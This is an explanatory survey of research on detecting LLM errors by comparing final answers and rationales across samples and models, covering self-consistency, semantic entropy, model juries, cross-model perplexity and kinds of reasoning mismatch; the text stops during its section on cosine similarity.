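# Disagreement between AI models about reasons, compared with disagreement about answers, as a way to detect errors

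## Answers, reasons and errors: what is being compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One way to look for errors is to ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and compare the replies. The comparison can cover only the final answers or also the reasons given for them. Developers have long treated matching answers as a sign of correctness. A newer question is whether differences in the reasons can reveal errors when the answers match.

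*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a medical example of why comparing reasons as well as answers might matter. Three AI agents consider a patient whose heart beats too slowly. All three choose atropine, the correct first-line drug, but they disagree about how it works. One writes that it stimulates the β1-adrenergic receptors, through which adrenaline speeds up the heart. Another writes, correctly, that it blocks the M2 muscarinic receptors, through which the vagus nerve slows the heart. The third writes that it inhibits acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger between nerves. These mechanisms exclude one another, so even a reader who doesn't know which is correct can tell that at least two of the explanations are false. Comparing only the answers would not reveal these errors.

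Wang and Yang's atropine case is an illustration and does not come from a logged run. Their debate experiments did produce a milder case, with three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B. The question described a 52-year-old man in shock from internal bleeding. Two of the copies wrote that the resistance of the blood vessels falls in this kind of shock, when it rises because the body narrows its vessels to keep blood flowing. Both corrected themselves later in the same reply and chose the right treatment.

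An *answer* is the final output that someone can mark right or wrong, such as an option letter, a number or a verdict. A *rationale* is the text a model gives to support its answer. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a rationale that sets out intermediate steps towards the answer, mainly because working in steps improves their performance. A rationale does not necessarily show what produced the answer.

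*Answer disagreement* means that final answers differ. *Reason disagreement* means that rationales differ, whether or not the answers do. The atropine rationales are *contradictory* because they cannot all be true. Rationales are *complementary* when they differ but are both right, as when one doctor justifies a drug by citing a guideline and another by describing its mechanism. These terms apply both to two separately trained models and to two samples of one model. Samples are replies to the same question that differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Much of the research uses samples of one model, or one model playing several roles. This is a limitation because copies of a model share whatever it has learned wrongly.

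### Why anyone wants an error detector

An error detector gives each output a suspicion score, which people use to decide whether to check the output, withhold it or let it through. Nobody needs a detector if they have a reliable answer key, but answer keys exist mostly for exams and benchmarks, and people mostly want models for work that nobody has done yet.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages of the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. An estimated 2.9% of the translations contained a major error, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase. Few people read Pali well enough to find those errors, and having them check every translation would defeat the purpose of using a model. Metzger used an existing English translation to grade the error detectors,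 which had to work without it.

Missed errors do more harm in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, even though they had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. A good detector would send doubtful questions to a clinician before anyone saw the model's suggestion.

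*Cross-model disagreement* is one way to detect errors without labels, which are the entries in an answer key. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model produces an answer and a separate model computes how probable that answer is, word by word. A low probability counts as disagreement. This method doesn't require a second written answer, but it leaves the first model's reasons unexamined.

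Answer keys are less reliable than they look. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective.

### What the detector is supposed to find

"Error" covers several things, and studies that look alike on the surface often measure different ones.

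The most obvious error to detect is a wrong answer, which is the target of Wang and colleagues' medical study. They took eight samples from one small model, Qwen3-8B, on each question of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On 746 questions all eight samples agreed from the start, and on 100 of those the shared answer was wrong. Counting votes cannot separate these 100 from the other 646, because the vote was unanimous on all of them. Any sign of error in the samples would have to be in something other than the answers.

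A detector might instead look for a wrong reason behind a right answer, as in the atropine case. Studying this requires marking the answer and the argument separately, as Yeadon and colleagues did. They collected 237 numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from three separately trained models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), then marked whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. They did not count a gap in the argument as a false claim. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

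Most of the errors in those 24 solutions had little effect. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the requested result. Only two solutions reached the right answer by an argument that failed to support it. In one, the question was which way a resonance frequency moves when a player fits a mute to a violin. The model argued from a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity, and concluded "down", which happened to be correct. A detector that flags every false step will therefore flag many solutions that a busy reader would accept.

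Wrong reasons are also harder to label reliably than wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. For solutions in both sets, the labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, but on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%. When both sets identified a faulty step, it was the same step about half the time. Any score for a detector of bad reasons depends on such labels, so it is uncertain too.

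Sound reasoning and correct answers do not always go together. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in which flawed medical reasoning led to a correct answer and another in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but answered wrongly.

Some studies look instead for questions on which people disagree. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one model five roles, including a defender of free expression and a reviewer focused on harm, and had each role decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 items from a hate-speech dataset. They wanted to identify the items that had most divided human annotators. A rule that used both the decisions and the similarity of the reasoning caught 85% of these items, and 40% of its flags were correct, compared with a third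 for random flagging. A rule that used only the divergence in reasoning caught 92%, but just 35% of its flags were correct, barely better than chance. These results don't measure error detection, because an item that divides thoughtful people may have no correct answer.

Contested questions still complicate error detection, because they also produce disagreement between models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how language models and human coders label texts, and finds that the models disagree with one another mostly on the texts that the humans also disagree about. A detector built on answer disagreement will therefore flag ambiguous questions along with wrong answers.

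Reasons have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral scenarios to human annotators and several models. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. For those about everyday morality, the annotators also chose the principles behind a verdict of "wrong", such as harm or promise-keeping. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap in chosen principles was only 0.42 between different people and 0.35 between people and models. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, and it would be odd to call one of them mistaken just because of that.

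### How to score a detector

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. Detectors A and B each rank the ten answers from most to least suspicious. A puts the wrong answers at ranks 1, 2 and 8, and B puts them at 2, 4 and 5. A human reviewer has time to check only the top of each list. The *review budget* is the number or share of answers the reviewer can check. *Precision* is the share of the checked answers that are wrong. *Recall* is the share of all the wrong answers that the check catches.

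| Detector | AUROC | Precision, top 2 | Recall, top 2 | Precision, top 5 | Recall, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 0.76 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the whole ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, and both rankings place the wrong answer higher in 16 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.76. Despite the equal scores, A is better for a reviewer who has time to check only two answers, while B is better for one who can check five.

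*Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that if *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, recall averaged over every possible budget equals exactly *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × AUROC. For both detectors above, this is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.76, or about 0.68. The average gives a 90% budget as much weight as a 10% budget, although hardly anyone who wants a detector can review 90% of the output.

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out. This makes it useful for comparing models with different error rates, but it also means that a respectable AUROC can go with very low precision when errors are rare. For Metzger's translations, one score combined the rarity of the Pali passage with the distance between a model's translation and those of the other two models. Reviewing the top 20% of translations by this score would catch an estimated 60.6%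 of the major errors, compared with 40.9% using the distance alone. Only 8.9% of the translations reviewed using the combined score would contain a major error, though that is still about three times the rate from reviewing at random.

Even a perfect ranking by risk might not be the best order for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, the resources a check requires and whether the reviewer can act on the problem.

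### How software compares two texts

Comparing option letters is trivial, but comparing paragraphs of reasoning requires a model. Most studies use *embedding similarity*, *natural language inference* (NLI), or both. Embedding similarity converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related content, and measures how close the lists are. NLI uses a model to label a pair of statements as entailing (if the first is true, so is the second), contradictory or neutral.

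Embeddings capture shared subject matter well but negation badly, so "atropine blocks the receptor" and "atropine does not block the receptor" can have similar embeddings. Wang and Yang therefore let a contradiction label from NLI override the similarity score. Even so, pairs of agents that chose *different* answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95 out of 1 on the combined measure, because medical explanations of the same case share so much vocabulary.

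One weakness of NLI is that people do not always agree on the labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. In one dataset, all four annotators gave the same label to only 44% of the pairs. Sometimes two annotators both noted that the first sentence did not mention something in the second, but one labelled the pair neutral and the other labelled it a contradiction. Software trained on such labels will sometimes report a contradiction where a careful reader would see only an omission.

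### Two forms of the question

Whether reasons help to detect errors can mean two things. The first is whether ranking outputs by reason disagreement finds more errors than ranking them by answer disagreement, within the same review budget. The second is whether reasons add anything once the answers are known. The 746 unanimous medical votes isolate the second question, because every answer-based score is tied there and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any signal in the rationales that reliably beats 0.5 is therefore a gain.

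The result also depends on which errors the detector is meant to find. In the physics solutions from Yeadon and colleagues, a checker that had a correct answer key and flagged only wrong final answers would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions with no false alarms. That is excellent by the usual measures, but the checker would miss all 24 solutions that contain a false step and still end in the right answer.

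Checking for disagreement about reasons can be useful even if it catches fewer errors than checking for disagreement about answers. For example, answer disagreement might catch 70 out of 100 wrong answers, and reason disagreement 50. If 15 of those 50 are among the 30 that answer disagreement missed, using both catches 85, provided that reviewers have time to check the extra flags.

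## What disagreement between answers catches and what it misses

Researchers first compared a model's answers to make it more accurate, and only later to detect its errors. They started with *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user prompts one model to reason step by step, samples many replies to the same question, and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

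In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Its single most probable reply subtracts only the first 20 miles and gives 40. Two sampled replies both give the correct 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method relies on different sound arguments leading to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong ones.

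A vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues also noticed that the model was right more often when more of its samples agreed. They suggested reading low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure, which meant that voting could be used to detect errors as well as choose answers.

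In another of their examples, the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. It correctly replied "no", but supported this with population figures for two Albanys, neither quite right. A vote counts that reply as full support for "no" despite the errors in its figures.

### Answers in free text

Voting requires answers that match exactly, which works for numbers and option letters but not for sentences. *Semantic entropy* extends the idea to free text by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten replies to each question and put two replies in the same group if each entailed the other. For a question about fado, "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" count as the same answer.

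The score then measures how widely the replies spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives semantic entropy as −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of replies in group *k*. Suppose eight replies fall into groups of five, two and one. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is about 0.90 with natural logarithms. Eight replies with eight different meanings would score log 8, or about 2.08. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a variant that weights each reply by its probability under the model instead of counting all replies equally.

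Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, against 0.691 for an entropy that treats every change of wording as a change of answer. Semantic entropy sometimes separates answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

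Semantic entropy is meant to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with the randomness of sampling. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not suit consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

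### When every sample agrees

When every sample agrees, the share of votes is always 1 (8/8, for example) and the semantic entropy is always 0 (−1 × log 1). Weighting the replies by probability makes no difference, because the weights add up to 1 and all belong to one group. So neither score can separate right answers from wrong ones among unanimous votes, such as the 746 on medical questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this harms detectors. For each question they took a model's most probable reply and 15 random samples. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a *self-consistent error*, which is a unanimous error within one model. They called every other wrong answer an *inconsistent error*. They then tested each detector on equal numbers of the two kinds, mixed with the same number of right answers. These are the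 AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The scores below 0.5 probably result from how the test selects errors. Self-consistent errors have no spread, while some right answers have a little, so the detector ranks those right answers as more suspicious. The trained classifier did best on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a model's internal state contains information about these errors that its answers lack. However,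 the classifier needs labelled examples and still did worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones.

Some of these errors repeat popular misconceptions. Asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, one model answered aluminium every time. The correct answer is magnesium, but Tan and colleagues found blogs and articles that give aluminium. They also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series made far fewer inconsistent errors on SciQ than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models get larger, resampling can expose a smaller share of the remaining errors.

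### How often high agreement misleads

Most uses of agreement do not require unanimity. A developer might accept any answer that at least 80% of samples share, and then needs to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how closely a model's agreement with itself tracks the correctness of its majority answer. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples, drawing 50 per question from three models in OpenAI's 2025 gpt-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The Spearman correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation between the two rankings and 1 means a perfect match.

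Samples from the largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with each other most often, but their agreement was the least useful guide to whether an answer was right. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often on the same questions, but the model was right slightly more often overall (52% against 48%) and was wrong in only 36% of its high-agreement cases. Ding saw a similar pattern in a small check of Anthropic's models on 48 GPQA questions, where Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's but Opus answered fewer questions correctly.

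The 48% figure is approximate because the course did not record which versions of the models people used, and a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. Ding reran part of the test with known versions and again found that gpt-4.1 was more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini but not more accurate. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran gpt-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, so the errors were not just bad luck in sampling.

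Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also reflect an option's position instead of its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, and accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, although with so few questions the margins of error overlap. The majority answer from gpt-4.1-mini kept the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. When a model has a position bias like this, its answers will agree for a reason unrelated to the subject, and asking again with the options in the same order will not reveal the problem.

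Agreement is a weak signal, but it can still reduce the number of samples needed. In a simulation on the same data, a rule that stopped sampling once enough answers matched used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Ding did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that longer reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, so it may not make agreement more trustworthy.

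To measure this, Althoubi used a *collision index*, which is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is the sum of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) over all wrong answers, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and that two of eight samples give it. The vote then depends on the other six:

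| The six wrong answers | Collision index | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 15, 20, 21, 30, 48 | 0 / 30 = 0 | 12 (right) |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 9, 20 | (4 × 3) / 30 = 0.4 | 15 (wrong) |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | (6 × 5) / 30 = 1 | 15 (wrong) |

The model is right equally often in all three rows. What changes is whether its mistakes cancel out or add up.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3, which has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model would have mixed in the effects of size and training. The test covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The collision index was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style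 maths problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

Thinking also makes the model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong might be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. This left too few problems for one comparison, but the index still rose in the other nine. Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, so the evidence is mainly that all the differences are in the same direction.

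Reasoning made voting less reliable on hard problems but left fewer of them, so the overall harm to voting was small. The spread of wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half the samples are right, since a right answer with a majority wins the vote regardless. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of Qwen3's samples were right on 37% of problems with thinking off and 14% with thinking on. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

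Agreement became slightly less useful for detecting errors when thinking was on. Pooled over the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller Qwen3 and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one, though the drop did not appear on every benchmark. These scores are still good, and far better than the gpt-4.1 results might suggest, partly because wrong answers can vary more on open-ended maths problems than on questions with four options.

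Multiple choice also limits how well any such detector can do, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model either can solve a question or guesses at random. Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On this assumption, it could solve (0.386 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 18%, of the questions, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A detector that reads only the model's output can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even if it recognised every answer that wasn't a guess, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which looks less poor compared with 0.735 than with a perfect 1.

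In the same study, counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the smaller Qwen3's replies detected errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi adjusted for reply length. Models write more when a problem is hard, and longer replies contain more hedges. Longer replies also give two rationales more room to differ, so a measure of reason disagreement might do well only because it tracks length.

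### Asking separately trained models

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can expose some errors that the first model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, other models consistently made the same error in 5% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In the remaining cases, the other model gave a different answer at least some of the time.

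Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the strongest case for comparing answers alone. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A jury of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved each problem once without seeing the candidates. The method chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most jurors. These are the percentages of problems on which each way of choosing found a right answer:

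| How the candidate was chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the 12 | 36.7 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| One model scores each full solution | 30.0 | 93.2 | 26.3 |
| AceMath-72B, a model trained to score maths solutions | 56.7 | 95.6 | 30.3 |
| Jury of four models | 56.7 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 56.7 | 98.6 | 53.0 |

The jury compared only final answers and did at least as well as the two scoring methods, which used every worked solution. Some of its leads are within the margin of error, including the one over AceMath-72B on MATH-500 and the one over the ordinary vote on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the jury's 20-point gain there amounts to six problems. The test doesn't show how well disagreement about reasons detects errors, because neither scoring method compared the rationales of different models.

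Taking more samples from one model did not produce the same benefit. On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 samples of Qwen3-235B reached 43.3% accuracy, while a vote among the four jurors, with one reply each, reached 70.0%. Liu attributes this to *error correlation*, which is how much more often models err together than they would if their errors were independent. It averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different developers, so even models from different developers made errors that were far from independent.

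Suppose four models each answer 30% of questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of questions. Under Liu's formula, which allows for correlation, all four would be wrong on about 12% at a correlation of 0.5. These errors are unanimous only when all four models give the same wrong answer. If each model that errs has a 50% chance of giving one popular wrong answer, unanimous errors occur on 0.12 × 0.5⁴, or a little under 1%, of questions. If the chance is 90%, they occur on about 8%. With correlations and popular wrong answers measured on labelled questions, a fuller version of the formula predicted the rate of unanimous errors on seven benchmarks to within about one percentage point on average.

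The accuracy of the jury's unanimous answers differed greatly by subject. On MATH-500, the jury was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. Its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam covering many subjects. No rule based on the jury's answers alone can do better, because accepting only unanimous answers already excludes every question on which the jurors differ.

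The ceiling for GPQA is based on only six unanimous errors out of 198 questions, and Liu examined each one. Two were correct answers that the grading software rejected because of their format. Counting them as right raises the accuracy of unanimous answers to about 85%. In one of the other four errors, every juror gave an energy per mole where the official answer was per gram. In another, all four jurors linked a spectral line to the best-known source of such lines. Grading may also have distorted results beyond these six cases. The jury's majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, while Althoubi measured 51% for the far smaller Qwen3-8B with thinking off.

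Jurors that make the same assumption may well give matching reasons too, so comparing their reasons would not expose the error either. Ding also found models from different developers making the same mistakes. gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 GPQA questions they both got wrong, compared with about five expected by chance.

The jury's advantage in choosing answers does not automatically carry over to deciding which answers a person should check. On AIME 2024, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples of single models, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels got more problems right, but agreement among samples of a single model separated right answers from wrong ones better, by 0.10 to 0.13 AUROC. The test's thirty problems are too few to settle the matter, and each score measures how well a method detects its own errors, which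 differ between the two methods. Still, the result is a reason to test error detection directly rather than infer it from the accuracy of the vote.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

A jury is expensive because every member has to solve every problem. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* is cheaper, because the second model, or verifier, only reads the first model's answer. *Cross-model perplexity* takes the probabilities that the verifier gives to the answer's *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and combines them into one number:

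CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log *p*(token *t*)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If it gives both 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. High values flag a likely error. A companion score, *cross-model entropy*, measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whichever token the first model chose there.

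On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The verifier did not have to be much stronger than the model it checked, and the best result, 0.896, came from two models of about the same size, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions and the equally accurate Qwen2.5-7B checked them, the AUROC was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

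Having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether the two match works better than perplexity but takes more computation. Among pairs in which the verifier was clearly more accurate, answer matching had an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, compared with 0.749 for perplexity, and 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.623. The GSM8K score is high partly because some pairs differ widely in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B solves 90% of GSM8K problems and Llama-1B solves 37%, so when they disagree the smaller model is almost always wrong, and the AUROC is 0.985. When Llama-3-8B checked Mistral-7B, which is only seven points less accurate, answer matching scored 0.815, still higher than perplexity at 0.704.

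On MMLU the verifier scores only an option letter, but on GSM8K it scores the whole worked solution, up to 256 tokens, so the GSM8K result is partly a test of reasons. A further experiment on eight pairs of models compared scoring the full solution with scoring only the digits of the final answer. Including the reasoning raised the mean AUROC slightly, from 0.618 to 0.663, although the digits alone did better for two of the pairs.

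This comparison does not fully separate reasons from answers, because the verifier reads the working before it scores the final number. If the working contains a mistake and the number follows from it, the verifier will give that number a high probability. When the verifier solves the problem itself, it doesn't start from the other model's mistake, which may help explain why comparing answers did so much better. Scoring the working has a different weakness, because the verifier can give a sentence low probability when the sentence is false, but also when it would have worded the same point differently.

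## What counts as disagreement about reasons, and how it is measured

Rationales are harder to compare than final answers, which either match or don't once the format is settled. Two rationales can differ in wording, detail or line of argument without either being wrong. A measure of disagreement about reasons has to distinguish these differences from false statements, and existing measures do this poorly.

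### Kinds of mismatch

Suppose two models are asked whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 91 = 7 × 13. In every row of this table, both models correctly answer "no".

| Kind of mismatch | First rationale | Second rationale | Must one contain an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory reasons | 3 divides 91 exactly. | 3 leaves a remainder of 1, but 7 divides 91 exactly. | Yes |
| Complementary reasons | 91 is 7 × 13. | 91 is 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3). | No |
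| Different levels of detail | 91 is 7 × 13. | 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, but 7 does, and the result is 13. | No |
| Different words for one idea | 91 is a multiple of 7. | 7 is a factor of 91. | No |
| Missing rationale | 91 is 7 × 13. | (none) | No |

Only the contradictory pair proves that a rationale contains an error, and even there the answer is right, as it is in the atropine case. Compatible rationales can also be wrong. If one model wrote that 3 divides 91 and the other that 9 does, both would be wrong without contradicting each other.

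Wang and Yang use the same five kinds, plus a sixth for rationales that only partly overlap. Their software sorts cases by fixed rules. For example, it records a difference in detail when one rationale has more than twice as many steps as the other, and contradictory reasons when the rate of contradiction between steps exceeds 0.3. They applied these rules to their debates between copies of one model, using the 50 correctly answered questions with the least similar reasoning from each of two medical benchmarks. Of these 100 cases, 41 were complementary, 27 differed in detail, 26 included a copy that gave no reasoning, 3 differed in terminology and 3 were contradictory.

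So contradictions were rare even among the worst-matched rationales. The share might be higher among independent replies, because copies that debate tend to drop the statements they disagree on, and higher still among wrong answers, which this sample excluded. Wang and Yang class complementary reasons as a severe mismatch and contradictory reasons as a moderate one. This suits their aim of finding out whether agents share a line of reasoning, but for finding errors, contradictory reasons should count as the more severe mismatch.

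### Four states from two comparisons

When a checker compares both answers and reasons, each can agree or disagree, which gives four combinations. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) define these in *Knowing When to Escalate* for a panel of agents that each give a decision and a rationale. As in their earlier hate-speech study, the agents were one model in five roles, this time GPT-5.4-Nano.

Answer agreement, *q*, is the share of agents that chose the most popular decision. Reason similarity, *S*, is the average similarity over all pairs of rationales:

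*S* = (2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))) × Σ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ),

where *N* is the number of agents and the sum covers each pair once. Five agents make ten pairs. Two thresholds then divide the cases:

| | Answers agree (*q* ≥ 0.80) | Answers disagree (*q* < 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales similar (*S* ≥ 0.72) | Convergent agreement: accept the decision | Convergent disagreement: send to a person |
| Rationales dissimilar (*S* < 0.72) | Divergent agreement: accept the decision and keep the different explanations | Divergent disagreement: look for more context |

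The actions in the table are defaults that Wawer and Chudziak proposed in the earlier study, and legal or safety rules can override them.

One item in the later study accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying what "we" had built. The agents noticed similar features in it, including a reference to a group, degrading language and a political context. The agents focused on harm and on community norms chose to remove it, and those focused on free expression and on the law chose to keep it. The fifth agent's decision could only make the split three to two, so *q* was 0.6 and the case counted as convergent disagreement.

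Wawer and Chudziak interpret this state as a likely conflict of values, because the agents describe the item similarly but weigh it differently. They concede that missing context could also explain the split, since it is unclear who "these people" are. On a factual question, the same state would suggest a different cause, such as a mistake in the last step of an otherwise shared argument.

Divergent agreement is the important state for finding errors that matching answers hide, and researchers interpret it in opposite ways. Wawer and Chudziak treat it as mildly reassuring, since agents that reason differently and still reach the same decision may have reached it independently. Wang and Yang treat it as a warning that the agreement is superficial. Either interpretation can be right in a given case, because a low *S* can mean that the reasons are complementary, which gives the answer some independent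 support, or that they contradict each other.

The thresholds that separate the states are also somewhat arbitrary. Wawer and Chudziak fixed the agreement threshold at 0.80 in advance, so at least four of the five agents had to agree. They chose the rationale similarity threshold of 0.72 by trying values between 0.60 and 0.85 on 200 separate items and keeping the one that best identified items on which human annotators disagreed. In their earlier study, they call such a threshold a policy parameter and do not claim that reasons start to differ at that point. With these settings, 832 of the 1,000 test items had dissimilar rationales, which is unsurprising because the prompts tell each agent to prioritize something different.

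### Cosine similarity of whole rationales

The similarity in these definitions is *cosine similarity*, the usual way to compare embeddings. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|).

For two embeddings of only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

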